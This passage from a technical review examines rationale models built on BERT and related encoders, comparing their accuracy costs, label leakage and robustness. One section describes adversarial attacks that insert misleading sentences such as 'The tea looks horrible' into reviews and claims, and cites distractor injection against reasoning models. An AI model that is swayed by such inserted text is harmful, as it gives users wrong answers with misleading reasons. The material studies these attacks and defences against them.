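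The Amazon scores need some care because macro F1 gives all three labels equal weight. In the music test set, 94% of the 25,444 reviews have the same label, so a third of the score depends on only 601 reviews and another third on 1,019. BERT's losses may be larger there partly because a neutral review often mixes praise and complaint, and a selection of about eight words may keep only one side.

HardKuma also trains its selector and predictor together, while FRESH trains them separately. Their rationales are similar in length on five of the datasets, but on SST HardKuma kept more than half of each sentence on average, with a standard deviation of 26 points between seeds. It still lost more performance than FRESH, which kept a fifth. Because the methods differ in more than their backbone, the table can't show how much of the difference in performance comes from BERT.

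Chrysostomou and Aletras tried HardKuma on BERT and found that, even after tuning, it did at best about as well as the recurrent version, but they give no scores for it. If it matched the recurrent version's 77.6 on SST, it would be 12.5 points behind full-text BERT, compared with 4.1 behind the recurrent baseline. The stronger backbone would then have tripled the accuracy loss without improving the rationale model.

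### How much depends on the scoring method

Chrysostomou and Aletras also ran FRESH with four other ways of scoring words. Plain attention uses the attention weight alone. Input times gradient multiplies a word's vector by its gradient. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. DeepLift compares how strongly each neuron responds to the real input and to an empty one. All of them use the same backbone and length budget.

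| Scoring method | SST, 20% | IMDB, 2% | Yelp, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 90.1 | 91.1 | 96.9 |
| Scaled attention | 87.7 | 87.9 | 94.0 |
| DeepLift | 84.4 | 87.2 | 93.6 |
| Plain attention | 81.1 | 80.4 | 90.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 76.8 | 59.7 | 71.9 |
| Input times gradient | 76.3 | 59.8 | 70.5 |

The loss on SST is 2.4 points with the best scoring method and 13.8 with the worst. On IMDB, where a 2% budget leaves about five words, it ranges from 3.2 to 31.4. A poor scoring method can therefore lose many more points than replacing a recurrent network with BERT gains. Plain attention scored 81.1 on SST, matching the 0.81 that Jain and colleagues reported for FRESH in 2020. Most of their 9-point loss on SST was therefore avoidable, because scaled attention recovers 6.6 points of it from the same number of words.

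Some of those 6.6 points may come from leakage of the first classifier's prediction rather than from better evidence. Scaled attention uses the gradient of the label that the first classifier predicts, so it can favour words that support this label over words that count against it. Zheng and colleagues' selector does this by design, picking the three most positive words after a positive prediction. The new predictor could then recover the first classifier's answer from the choice of words. But the two weakest methods also depend on the predicted label and scored below plain attention, so this dependence alone doesn't raise the score. Chrysostomou and Aletras didn't test for leakage.

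With scaled attention, unbroken spans did worse than separate words. The score fell from 87.9 to 83.2 on IMDB and from 94.0 to 91.8 on Yelp, and by less than a point on SST. With input times gradient, spans did better, raising the Yelp score from 70.5 to 81.8. Chrysostomou and Aletras checked whether the scoring methods with the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness also led to the best FRESH scores, which would let a designer choose a method without training a predictor for each. The rank correlation with sufficiency was 0.97 on SST but −0.11 on the music reviews, and they conclude that neither measure is a reliable guide. The Amazon correlations are doubtful because several of the integrated gradients scores there are identical to another method's, down to the standard deviation, which suggests copying errors.

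### Reviews from a different source

Models in use have to handle texts unlike their training data, so Chrysostomou and Aletras trained each model on one dataset and tested it, without further training, on the other two in its group of three, for twelve pairs in all. HardKuma's score was not significantly different from the recurrent full-text model's in 9 of the 12 pairs. FRESH's score, with its better scoring methods, was not significantly different from full-text BERT's in 5. They conclude that rationale models can work on new sources without losing much accuracy.

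The counts make HardKuma look better than it was. A t-test finds a difference significant only if it is large compared with the variation between runs, and HardKuma's runs varied a lot. Trained on SST and tested on IMDB, it scored 65.7 against 71.9 for the full-text model, but this 6.2-point loss was not significant because the standard deviation was 15.1. FRESH lost only 2.5 points on the same pair, but its loss was significant because its standard deviation was 0.2. In another of HardKuma's nine successes, from IMDB to Yelp, it scored 47.2 against the full-text model's 41.0. Random guessing would score about 50, so neither model had learned anything that carried over.

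FRESH on BERT scored higher than HardKuma in 11 of the 12 pairs, but on average it fell further below its own baseline, by 5.4 points compared with HardKuma's 2.2. More than two fifths of FRESH's average loss came from one pair. When trained on Yelp and tested on SST, FRESH with scaled attention scored 59.3, while full-text BERT scored 86.8.

Rationale length may explain this failure. On a new dataset, FRESH kept that dataset's usual share of the text, so a predictor trained on Yelp fragments of about 15 words received only about three words on SST.

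| Trained on | Tested on | Words kept in training | Words kept in the test | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | SST | 15 | 3 | 27.5 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 15 | 5 | 10.6 |
| IMDB | SST | 5 | 3 | 4.9 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 5 | 15 | 3.2 |
| SST | IMDB | 3 | 5 | 2.5 |
| SST | Yelp | 3 | 15 | −0.2 |

The loss is greatest where the test fragments are much shorter than the training fragments, and almost disappears where they are longer. Six pairs are too few to separate the effect of length from other differences between the datasets, but the pattern suggests that a predictor meant for varied texts should train on short fragments. Chrysostomou and Aletras offer a different explanation, which could also be true: the models rely on words typical of their training data. In a review that calls a pastry "amazing" and says one "must taste" it, the model trained on Yelp gave weight to "must taste", while the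 two trained on film reviews gave it to "amazing".

### What goes wrong when BERT trains jointly

FRESH avoids joint training, in which BERT must learn selection from the predictor's feedback. Several researchers had noticed that joint training works poorly with BERT, and Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*. On beer reviews labelled for aroma, the 2016 method had a rationale F1 of 41.8 with a one-layer GRU (a common type of recurrent network), 44.9 with three layers and 32.0 with BERT. FR, the method with a shared encoder, fell from 50.2 with a one-layer GRU to 39.5 with BERT. The BERT figures come from an earlier paper by other researchers, so some of the difference may be due to their implementation.

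Accuracy moved in the opposite direction. When Yuan and colleagues trained the 2016 method themselves, with the method keeping 20% of the words, it was 82% accurate on aroma with BERT and 78% with a GRU. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the BERT model.

They then counted how often the BERT model was right for no visible reason. A prediction counts as a failure of the rationale if all of the following hold:

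- The predicted label is correct.
- The rationale contains at most a share θ₁ of the words that people marked.
- At least a share θ₂ of the rationale is punctuation, prepositions, pronouns, articles or conjunctions.

At the strictest setting (θ₁ = 0.2 and θ₂ = 0.5), 12.4% of the test reviews were failures. Lowering θ₂ to 0.3 raised the rate to 47.7%, and raising θ₁ to 0.3 as well brought it to 69.8%. Yuan and colleagues report that the GRU model failed much less often.

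The condition about function words is weaker than it sounds. The invented film review from the first section has 18 tokens, counting the comma and the full stop, and nine of them belong to the listed categories, so a random selection from ordinary prose could easily pass even the 50% threshold. The failure rates mainly show that BERT's selector often missed what people had marked and that the predictor got the label right anyway. A code could explain this, but the predictor could also be right by default if most reviews have the same label.

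Yuan and colleagues blame the similarity of BERT's word vectors. After twelve layers of mixing information between words, the vectors may have become so alike that the selector can't tell "aroma" from a comma. They measure this with the total variance of the vectors in a text. If hᵢⱼ is the j-th number in the vector of word i, and h̄ⱼ is the average of that number over the n words, the measure is

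Σⱼ [Σᵢ (hᵢⱼ − h̄ⱼ)² / (n − 1)].

For two words with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the total is 1. For (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), it is 0.04. On hotel reviews, this measure was much lower in the last layer than in the other layers of BERT and two similar networks, ELECTRA and RoBERTa. This was true of both the base and large versions.

Halving every vector would cut the total to a quarter without making the words any harder to tell apart, so the drop in the last layer could partly reflect smaller vectors. Yuan and colleagues also support their reading with the attention weights, which become more alike from word to word in the later layers. Their explanation fits well with label leakage. If every word's vector carries a summary of the whole review, the selector can infer the likely label from any position and signal it by selecting almost any word.

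They also argue that BERT's rationales are poor partly because it strengthens misleading correlations between aspects. They trained a GRU and a BERT classifier to judge appearance equally well, then tested both on aroma and palate. BERT did better on both, which they take as a sign that it links the aspects more strongly. In their example review, however, the beer looks good but smells and tastes bad, and the BERT classifier got all three aspects right while the GRU called all three positive. That looks more like a better general ability to recognize sentiment. It could still harm a rationale model, since a predictor that recognizes praise of any kind does little to train the selector to pick praise of the right aspect.

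### Splitting the network in two

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, PLMR, uses the lower layers of one pretrained network as the selector and the upper layers as the predictor. In a twelve-layer BERT, the first seven layers select and the other five predict. The selector therefore works with vectors that still differ from word to word. Two of its layers also discard words in stages, so that irrelevant words stop influencing the rest. Rationale F1 was highest with seven selector layers. With fewer, the selector captured the text's meaning less well, and with more, its vectors became too similar.

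During training, the predictor also learns from the full text. The loss is

L(rationale) + L(full text) + λ h(L(rationale) − L(full text)) + penalties for length and scattering,

where h is any increasing function. The third term pushes the rationale to predict the label at least as well as the full text does. The choice of h matters more than it seems to. With h(x) = x, one of the two forms that Yuan and colleagues suggest, and their setting of λ = 1, the full-text loss cancels out and only twice the rationale loss remains. Their other form, an exponential, doesn't cancel in this way.

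The design may not guarantee faithful rationales. According to the equations, the predictor receives only the selected words. But to compute the full-text loss, the same upper layers take in the selector's internal vectors, the kind of input they handled in pretraining. If the finished model also gives the predictor these vectors for the selected words, they carry information from the discarded words, and the rationale is no longer faithful by construction. The description fits both readings, so anyone who adopts the method should check the code.

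The table compares BERT models that keep 10% of each beer review. Rationale F1 is multiplied by 100.

| Model | Appearance, accuracy | F1 | Aroma, accuracy | F1 | Palate, accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 method | 91.5 | 25.2 | 84.0 | 32.0 | 80.3 | 29.7 |
| PLMR without the full-text terms | 92.3 | 55.0 | 86.3 | 59.5 | 80.2 | 47.1 |
| PLMR | 98.2 | 56.8 | 85.5 | 64.0 | 85.4 | 50.2 |

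Splitting the network and discarding words in steps improves rationale F1 by 17 to 30 points, while accuracy changes by −0.1 to 2.3 points. The BERT version of the 2016 method therefore reached nearly the same accuracy with much worse rationales. The full-text terms add 5 to 6 points of accuracy on appearance and palate and lower it slightly on aroma.

In a second comparison, with GRU models, PLMR's accuracy on the same aspects and at the same budget is 85.6 on appearance instead of 98.2, and 92.9 on aroma instead of 85.5. The figures differ because Yuan and colleagues left out reviews longer than 120 tokens for the comparison with BERT models, as the earlier paper had done, but kept them for the GRU comparison. Filtering the reviews raised accuracy by about 13 points on appearance and lowered it by about 7 on aroma, and both changes are larger than most published differences between methods.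 A BERT score from one set therefore cannot be meaningfully compared with a GRU score from the other.

On the unfiltered data, PLMR beat the best GRU method at a 10% budget by 3 to 5 points of accuracy on each aspect. Yuan and colleagues also tried larger networks on the appearance aspect, keeping about 20% of the text.

| Backbone | Accuracy, base version | Accuracy, large version | Rationale F1, base version | Rationale F1, large version |
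|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.3 | 92.1 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| ELECTRA | 87.6 | 90.9 | 89.1 | 89.3 |
| RoBERTa | 84.2 | 91.7 | 87.5 | 89.0 |

The large versions are 3 to 8 points more accurate than the base versions, although their rationales agree with the human highlights about equally well. They probably select much the same words but interpret them better. These results don't show how much accuracy is lost by predicting from rationales, because Yuan and colleagues report no accuracy for a full-text model. A full-text BERT-large may have gained as much over BERT-base as the rationale model did, which would leave the gap unchanged.

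### A different target for the selector

The poor rationales may also come from the training objective. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) took a predictor trained with the 2016 method on beer aroma and gave it the human-marked words, with some replaced by random words from the same review. Once about 60% of the words were human-marked, raising that share hardly improved the predictor's accuracy or its loss. A selector that has found most of the evidence therefore gets almost no signal to find the rest. For example, if a review says the food is delicious and the writer likes it very much, either statement is enough to predict the label.

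The N2R method trains only the predictor on the prediction loss. The selector instead learns to maximise the length of the predictor's internal vector for the rationale, by minimising −log‖Enc(Z)‖. The reasoning is that a trained network responds strongly to the kind of input it has learned to use, while unfamiliar or uninformative input produces a vector close to zero. Unlike the prediction loss, this length kept growing as the share of genuine words approached 100%.

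With BERT and 10% of the text, N2R was 93.5% accurate on appearance and 91.0% on aroma, compared with 91.5% and 84.0% for the 2016 method. Its rationale F1 was 49.9 on appearance and 57.6 on aroma, compared with 25.2 and 32.0. N2R selected words about as precisely with BERT (80% on appearance and 74% on aroma) as with a GRU (82% and 70%). So using BERT doesn't have to make the selections worse if the selector is trained with a suitable objective. Liu and colleagues compared BERT models only with methods that others had already run on BERT, because some methods become very sensitive to their settings with it and tuning them all would have taken too much computing power. This sensitivity is a practical drawback of a pretrained backbone, and it means that some low BERT scores in the literature may reflect poor tuning. Their main comparisons, like those of PLMR, include no full-text model.

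Newer encoders may behave differently from BERT. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* found that when the models saw only the human highlights, confidence in the correct label generally fell for BERT but rose for ModernBERT, a 2024 encoder of similar size. ModernBERT seems to depend less on the surrounding words, which would help a predictor that never receives them. But both models were trained on full texts, so the result doesn't show how accurate ModernBERT would be if it were trained on rationales.

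### Small models and stronger teachers

The clearest test changes only the size of the backbone. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) compares BERT-base with the smaller BERT-small and BERT-mini on IMDB. Each selector trains jointly with a predictor of the same size, using the straight-through estimator, and keeps about 10% of a review cut at 256 tokens. The same experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object, uses image transformers of three sizes, which keep 15% of each picture's 196 patches. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten random seeds.

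| Backbone | Full input | Rationale model | Loss | Rationale model with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, BERT-base | 91.4 | 91.2 | 0.2 | – |
| IMDB, BERT-small | 88.9 | 88.1 | 0.8 | 90.6 |
| IMDB, BERT-mini | 87.7 | 86.3 | 1.4 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 98.4 | 96.4 | 2.0 | – |
| CIFAR-10, small | 98.1 | 88.9 | 9.2 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-10, tiny | 96.8 | 79.7 | 17.1 | 93.6 |

Here a stronger backbone both raises the rationale model's score and narrows the gap. The differences on IMDB are small but too large to be explained by variation between seeds, except for BERT-base's 0.2-point loss, which is indistinguishable from zero. On the photographs, the base and small models are almost equally accurate with the full image, but the small one loses more than four times as much accuracy when it must select part of the image. *Learn from A Rationalist* attributes this to the training problem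 behind interlocking, which is worse for weaker networks.

The last column shows a remedy called knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The teacher here is a rationale model with the base-size backbone. The student's training loss is

α L(student alone) + (1 − α) [λ Σₜ KL(teacher's choice for word t ‖ student's choice) + τ² KL(teacher's label ‖ student's label)],

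with α = 0.3 and λ = 0.5. The KL terms measure how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, both for keeping each word and for the label. The temperature τ is the one that controls the sharpness of the Gumbel-softmax gates, and it falls from 5 to 0.1 during training. The student therefore starts by copying the teacher's rough preferences and later has to match its definite choices. Nothing in the method requires the two networks to have the same internal structure, because they only need to agree on which words to keep. At test time the student works alone.

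With a teacher, BERT-small gained 2.5 points and BERT-mini 2.9. In one IMDB example, a review of a film also complains about a television adaptation. The complaint misled BERT-mini without a teacher, but after distillation the model labelled the review correctly.

The two students were 1.7 and 1.5 points more accurate than full-text models of the same size, so their accuracy cost, as usually calculated, is negative. *Learn from A Rationalist* suggests that the teacher's rationales contain predictive patterns that the small full-text models had not learned. But the students learned from a larger network, and the full-text baselines did not. Distillation is a standard way to improve small classifiers of any kind, so a fair baseline would be a BERT-small that reads whole reviews and learns from a full-text BERT-base. Without that baseline, the experiment shows that distillation improves small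 rationale models, but it doesn't show that selecting words is more accurate than reading the whole review.

In further tests on the photographs, the small model's accuracy rose from 88.9% to 96.7% when it copied only the teacher's selections, but fell to 70.2% when it copied only the teacher's labels. Copying the selections of another model of its own size and design raised it to 91.1%. Most of the small model's loss therefore came from failing to learn which patches to keep, since the same predictor did nearly as well as the large one once it had good selections to learn from. *Learn from A Rationalist* didn't repeat these tests on text.

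It also doesn't measure whether the rationales contain real evidence. The paper rejects overlap with human highlights as a standard, because a faithful rationale should expose whatever the model learned, even if that is the name of a hospital in a radiology report. It proposes accuracy at a fixed length instead. This standard can't detect leakage, which the paper acknowledges is a general weakness of jointly trained models. The paper argues that copying a teacher makes it harder for the student to develop a code of its own. That is plausible, but if the teacher used a code, the student would copy it along with the teacher's selections.

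The ambiguity is greatest for BERT-base, which lost 0.2 points. Reviewers repeat themselves, so 25 well-chosen words may be all a good predictor needs. But Yuan and colleagues, also using BERT, found accurate predictions from rationales that missed most of the evidence. The leakage check with a separate full-text predictor would help decide between the two explanations.

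## Accuracy on attacked or misleading text

Most of the accuracy losses described so far were measured on test texts that resemble the training texts and contain nothing meant to mislead the model. This may be unfair to rationale models, which could lose accuracy on ordinary texts but be better protected against attacks. If someone adds a misleading sentence to a review, a full-text classifier receives it as input, but a predictor that receives only the rationale is unaffected as long as the selector drops the sentence.

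Whether the rationale model is more accurate overall depends on how common attacks are. If it scores c points lower on ordinary texts and g points higher on attacked ones, it does better overall once the attacked share of texts exceeds c / (c + g). For a loss of 3 points and a gain of 5, that share is 37.5%.

### Adding one sentence

Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested the argument in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* by adding a sentence to each test text without changing its correct label. One beer review praises the drink's clear, copper-red colour, so its label for appearance is positive. They added "The tea looks horrible." A person would ignore this because the review is about a beer. Full-text BERT got the label right before the insertion and wrong after it. The rationale model's selector left out "horrible", so its predictor still output "positive".

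For reviews, the added sentence combines an irrelevant object with an adjective that points to the wrong label. For tasks with a claim or question, the added sentence imitates it. One passage in FEVER supports the claim that Jennifer Lopez was married. The added sentence, "Jason Bourne was unmarried", changes the name and reverses the adjective, so it looks relevant but has no bearing on the claim.

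Chen and colleagues rebuilt two rationale models, Paranjape and colleagues' bottleneck model and SPECTRA, with separate BERT networks for the selector and the predictor. None of the models was trained on attacked texts. The table gives accuracy in percent for every dataset except SQuAD. On SQuAD, the model answers a question with a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph, and the score is the word overlap (F1) with the correct answer. Each attacked score is the average of two scores, one with the attack sentence added at the start of the text and one with it added at the end. The beer reviews are labeled for appearance and the hotel reviews for cleanliness.

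| Dataset (share kept) | Full text | Full text, attacked | Bottleneck | Bottleneck, attacked | SPECTRA | SPECTRA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (40%) | 90.7 | 77.9 | 87.8 | 82.6 | 84.0 | 76.5 |
| MultiRC (20%) | 70.7 | 63.0 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
| SQuAD (70%) | 87.2 | 59.1 | 77.1 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 45.5 |
| Beer (10%) | 93.8 | 59.5 | 93.8 | 88.0 | 95.4 | 89.7 |
| Hotels (15%) | 99.5 | 79.3 | 94.0 | 59.3 | 94.5 | 51.3 |

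The rationale models' scores fell less than the full-text model's on every dataset except Hotels, and Chen and colleagues conclude that rationale models are generally more robust. But a model that starts with a lower score has less room to fall, and a user under attack cares about the score that remains. By that measure, the rationale models are clearly better only on the beer reviews, where they lead by about 30 points. The attack made the full-text model worse there than always giving the more common label, which would be right 68.9% of the time.

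On FEVER, the bottleneck model scores 2.9 points lower than the full-text model on ordinary passages and 4.7 points higher on attacked ones, so it does better overall only if more than 38% of passages contain an attack. On MultiRC, more than 90% would have to. On SQuAD and Hotels, both rationale models score lower than the full-text model with or without the attack.

The weaker attacks, which added a string of random words or an unrelated Wikipedia sentence, lowered every model's score by only 1 or 2 points, with little difference between models. A full-text classifier evidently handles that kind of noise without a rationale.

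### When the selector keeps the sentence

The hotel attack adds a sentence such as "My car is very filthy." One guest found the room small but clean, yet the rationale model labelled the review negative with this sentence added. Chen and colleagues measured how often the bottleneck model's selector kept the adjective from sentences of this form. It kept "dirty" or "clean" 98.5% of the time and "old" or "new" 50% of the time. On the beer reviews, it kept "horrible" or "fabulous" from a sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time.

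The hotel selector had learned to pick out words about cleanliness, whatever they described. The rationale models' accuracy probably fell further than the full-text model's because their predictors see so few words. "Filthy" may be one of a dozen words in a rationale, so it can influence the prediction more than it would in the whole review.

The usual measures of rationale quality barely reflected this failure. The bottleneck model's rationale F1 on Hotels fell only from 23.5 to 22.6 under attack, while its accuracy fell by 35 points. The selector kept just 18.4% of the inserted words, but this does not show that it ignored the attack. "My car is very filthy" has five words, so a selector that always kept only "filthy" would keep 20% of them.

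On FEVER, the bottleneck selector kept the inserted attack sentence in 56% of passages when it came at the start. The model was right 91.1% of the time when the selector kept the evidence and dropped the attack, and 73.6% of the time when it kept the attack and dropped the evidence. When the selector kept both, accuracy was 83.3%, so the predictor could often use the evidence and ignore the attack.

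The position of the attack sentence also made a large difference. On SQuAD, the bottleneck model scored 40.9 with the attack at the start of the paragraph and 72.1 with it at the end, compared with 77.1 without an attack. Chen and colleagues suspect that selectors learn positional biases from the training data.

Training on human highlights didn't teach the selector to avoid the inserted sentences. When Chen and colleagues added highlights to the bottleneck model's training, the selector still kept the inserted sentence in 88% of the FEVER passages. They note that the attack lowered the model's scores more with highlights than without. But highlights had also raised the ordinary scores by 2 to 9 points, and the attack removed that gain. The attacked scores were almost the same with and without highlights: 81.4 and 82.6 on FEVER, 63.7 and 63.6 on MultiRC, and 56.5 for both on SQuAD. Highlights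 likely didn't help against the attack because people tend to mark sentences that resemble the claim, and the inserted sentence imitates the claim.

### Training the selector to reject distractors

Chen and colleagues then added two random Wikipedia sentences to each training passage and penalised the selector for keeping them. The training helped even though these sentences, unlike those in the attack, were unrelated to the passage. The bottleneck selector now kept the attack in 9% of FEVER passages instead of 56%, and the model scored 87.6 on ordinary passages and 87.0 on attacked ones. It beat the full-text model by 9.1 points under attack, and it broke even with that model when 25% of passages were attacked, down from 38%.

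Adding the Wikipedia sentences to training helped much less when Chen and colleagues tried it on a full-text BERT that had learned to mark evidence as a second task. Its score on attacked FEVER text rose only from 77.1 to 78.7. The full-text model can still use a sentence that it marks as irrelevant, whereas a rationale model predicts without that sentence.

In *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) included the attack in training by adding a copy of every training text with a misleading sentence built from the claim or question. They compared full-text classifiers with rationale models whose selectors had learned to keep either everything except the inserted words or only the words that people had highlighted. The table gives accuracy in percent for BERT. The FEVER scores differ from those of Chen and colleagues partly because this study used only a quarter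 of the training data.

| Model | FEVER | FEVER, attacked | MultiRC | MultiRC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 88.2 | 78.9 | 68.6 | 62.6 |
| Full text, trained on attacked copies | 88.5 | 84.8 | 67.3 | 61.6 |
| Selector trained to drop only the attack | 87.1 | 87.7 | 69.6 | 66.2 |
| Selector trained on highlights, no attacked copies | 88.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 64.4 |
| Selector trained on highlights and attacked copies | 87.5 | 87.5 | 70.5 | 69.4 |

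The selector that learned to drop only the attack almost eliminated the damage on FEVER, but it kept about 97% of the other words. It filters out one kind of attack, and the text it keeps doesn't explain the label. Its small accuracy loss of 1.1 points is therefore not evidence that models lose little accuracy when they predict from short rationales.

The last row is more relevant, because that selector kept only 24% of the ordinary words on FEVER and 14% on MultiRC. It scored 0.7 points below the plain full-text model on ordinary FEVER passages and 8.6 points above it on attacked ones. The lead falls to 2.7 points if the full-text model is also trained on the attack, which requires knowing the attack in advance. With RoBERTa, the lead on FEVER shrinks to 0.7 points (93.4 against 92.7), and the full-text model is slightly ahead on MultiRC.

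When the training data included no attacked copies, training on human highlights worsened results on FEVER. Across both datasets and both backbones, selectors trained this way favored the misleading sentence over the rest of the passage, keeping 60 to 92% of the inserted words but only 8 to 18% of the others.

Accuracy under attack also doesn't show whether the attack changed the rationale. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* that inserted text can change the highlighted words without changing the prediction. A reader would then get a correct label with a misleading reason for it.

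Newer models that read their whole input remain vulnerable to inserted text. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a distractor at the end of the prompt lowered accuracy by up to 60% in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Further training on how to respond to distractors raised Qwen-3-8B's accuracy from 4.9% to 57.8% on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Like the results with attacked copies, this suggests that training can provide much of the protection without restricting what the model reads.

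### Clues that predicted the label in training

All these attacks add text that had no connection with the label during training. The argument for rationales no longer holds when the distractor reliably predicted the label in the training data. If every offensive post in a training set mentions a username and no other post does, a selector can keep only the username, and the predictor will label every training post correctly. The words that make a post offensive take up more space and predict the label less reliably, so the prediction loss and the length penalty are both lower for the username. When the model then receives a friendly post that mentions someone, it outputs "offensive".

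The rationale at least shows a developer the username, but some clues aren't words. If the offensive posts in training are all long, no highlighted word can show that the model relies on length. Liu and colleagues found that training can also create a misleading clue that was not in the original data.

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, built training sets of this kind. Each had 1,000 examples in which a clue, such as the text's length or the tense of its first verb, matched the label perfectly. The test sets kept their natural mix of clues and labels. The team trained GPT-3 either to output the label directly or to write an explanation and then the label, using human explanations as examples.

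On e-SNLI, reduced to two labels, the version without explanations was 91.6% accurate after normal training and 71.4% after training with a misleading clue, averaged over four clues. The version with explanations scored 89.2% and 84.4%, so it was 2.4 points worse after normal training and 13 points better after training with a clue. On claims about well-known people and things, it was 10 points better after training with a clue and matched the other version after normal training. Explanations didn't help with a clue on a task of choosing the more sensible of two sentences, and they lowered accuracy by 1.4 points after normal training. When post length was the clue for offensiveness, both versions were close to guessing, at 53.4% with explanations and 50.4% without.

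These models are not rationale models in the sense used here, because GPT-3 could still read the whole input when it chose the label and did not have to rely on its explanation. The improvement comes from training on human explanations. When people explain why a post is offensive, they mention its content and not its length, which is information the labels alone don't provide.

The link between explanation and label is even weaker in Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* Their models read the whole input and output the label before writing the explanation, so the explanation can't affect the label. They trained six models of 140 to 774 million parameters on up to 100,000 SNLI pairs, and on commonsense questions. One test used the pairs on which a shortcut fails. In SNLI, for example, the word "sleeping" is correlated with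 the label "contradiction", so a pair that contains "sleeping" but has another label is a hard case.

With 1,000 training examples, explanations raised the accuracy of BART-large, one of the bigger models, on these hard pairs from 73.8% to 75.9%, with a standard error of 0.9 on the gain. When Ross and colleagues shuffled the explanations among the pairs, accuracy fell by 2.5 points instead, so the gain depended on the content of the explanations. With much more training data, explanations lowered accuracy on the hard pairs for most of the models. A larger dataset may already teach a model what the explanations would have added, but that wouldn't explain why they did harm, and Ross and colleagues don't settle on a cause.

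Neither study tests a predictor that sees only a rationale. The closest evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who planted punctuation in the text as a misleading clue. The 2016 method almost always selected the clue, so restricting the predictor's input gave no protection.

A builder who suspects such clues has to look for them in the training data, because a test set from the same source will contain them too. *UNMASK* (2026) automates part of the search. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels, proposes surface patterns that the task shouldn't depend on, and writes each one as a small true-or-false test that a program can run on any text. The same tests could be run on a selector's rationales. A pattern that is much more common there than in the full texts would be a warning.

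## Writing an explanation first, then predicting from it

The explaining models in the previous section could read the whole input when they chose a label, regardless of what they wrote about it. In an explain-then-predict model, the predictor receives only an explanation written by another network, the explainer. The explainer can add knowledge that the input lacks, but it must learn to do so from human-written explanations, which few datasets include.

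### Explaining before or after the label

To build e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues showed crowd workers a pair of sentences from SNLI with its correct label and asked why the label was right. The workers highlighted the important words and then wrote an explanation that used at least half of those words. The researchers asked for sentences that make sense without the pair, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women". In a sample of 1,000 explanations, 9.6% were wrong. The rate was 19.6% for entailment pairs, where workers often gave only one of several necessary reasons.

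The 2018 experiments used recurrent networks. In the predict-then-explain model, one network encodes the two sentences, a classifier outputs the label, and another network writes an explanation that starts with the label as its first word. The training loss is

α L(label) + (1 − α) L(explanation),

with α = 0.6, the value that gave the best label accuracy on validation data. The classifier has the full pair, and its decision comes before the explanation, so the design doesn't restrict it.

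The explain-then-predict model has two separately trained networks. The explainer learns to write the human explanation from the sentence pair, without the label, and the predictor learns to output the label from an explanation alone. Camburu and colleagues tried the explainer with and without attention, which lets it use individual words of both sentences as it writes. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five random seeds.

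| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy cost | Explanations judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 84.01 | – | – |
| Predict, then explain | 83.96 | 0.05 | 34.68% |
| Explain, then predict | 81.59 | 2.42 | 49.8% |
| Explain, then predict, with attention | 81.71 | 2.30 | 64.27% |

Predicting from the explanation lowers accuracy by a little over two points, well beyond the standard deviations of 0.25 to 0.45, while explaining afterwards causes no measurable loss.

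The last column comes from the first 100 test pairs, which Camburu and colleagues graded by hand, with partial credit for incomplete reasons. It counts only the pairs the model labelled correctly. They conclude that explaining first lowers accuracy slightly but justifies more trust that a correct label has the right reason behind it. However, the comparison favours explaining first, because they chose the predict-then-explain model's settings for label accuracy and the other two models' settings for the quality of the writing, and they didn't test attention in the predict-then-explain model.

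The same column also counts against their conclusion. Even with attention, the model's explanations missed about a third of the credit on pairs that it labelled correctly. The predictor's only input was the explanation, so it often got the right label from one that was wrong or incomplete.

### Wording that gives the label away

The predictor was right 96.83% of the time when it read human explanations (see the first section). One possible reason is that a good explanation contains what a reader needs to work out the answer. Another is that people phrase explanations differently for each label, and the predictor recognises the phrasing.

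Take an invented pair, "A man plays guitar on a porch" and "A man is rehearsing for a concert". The label is neutral, because he may or may not be rehearsing. People might explain the three possible labels like this:

- Neutral: "Just because a man plays guitar doesn't mean he has a concert coming up."
- Entailment: "Playing guitar implies having a concert coming up."
- Contradiction: "A man cannot play on a porch and prepare for a concert at the same time."

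If the content words of the neutral explanation are replaced with nonsense, it reads, "Just because a blick wugs doesn't mean it has a dax," and the label is still obvious. A predictor could learn that "just because" goes with neutral, "implies" with entailment and "cannot … at the same time" with contradiction, and ignore everything else. The wording of a written explanation can therefore leak the label, as the selection of words can in a selected rationale.

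Camburu and colleagues had noticed such patterns. They listed templates for each label, such as "Just because … doesn't mean …" for neutral, and had workers rewrite the 11% of explanations that only copied the two sentences into one. This removed the emptiest explanations, but the stock phrasing remained because explanations that shorten or reword the sentences pass the filter.

For example, in one test pair, the first sentence has three firefighters coming out of a subway station, and the second has them putting out a fire inside one. The plain explainer wrote that their "putting out of a subway station" doesn't imply that they are putting out a fire. Camburu and colleagues gave this garbled explanation no credit, but the predictor correctly output "neutral". The explanation followed the pattern "The fact that ... doesn't imply ...", which is one of the listed templates for neutral.

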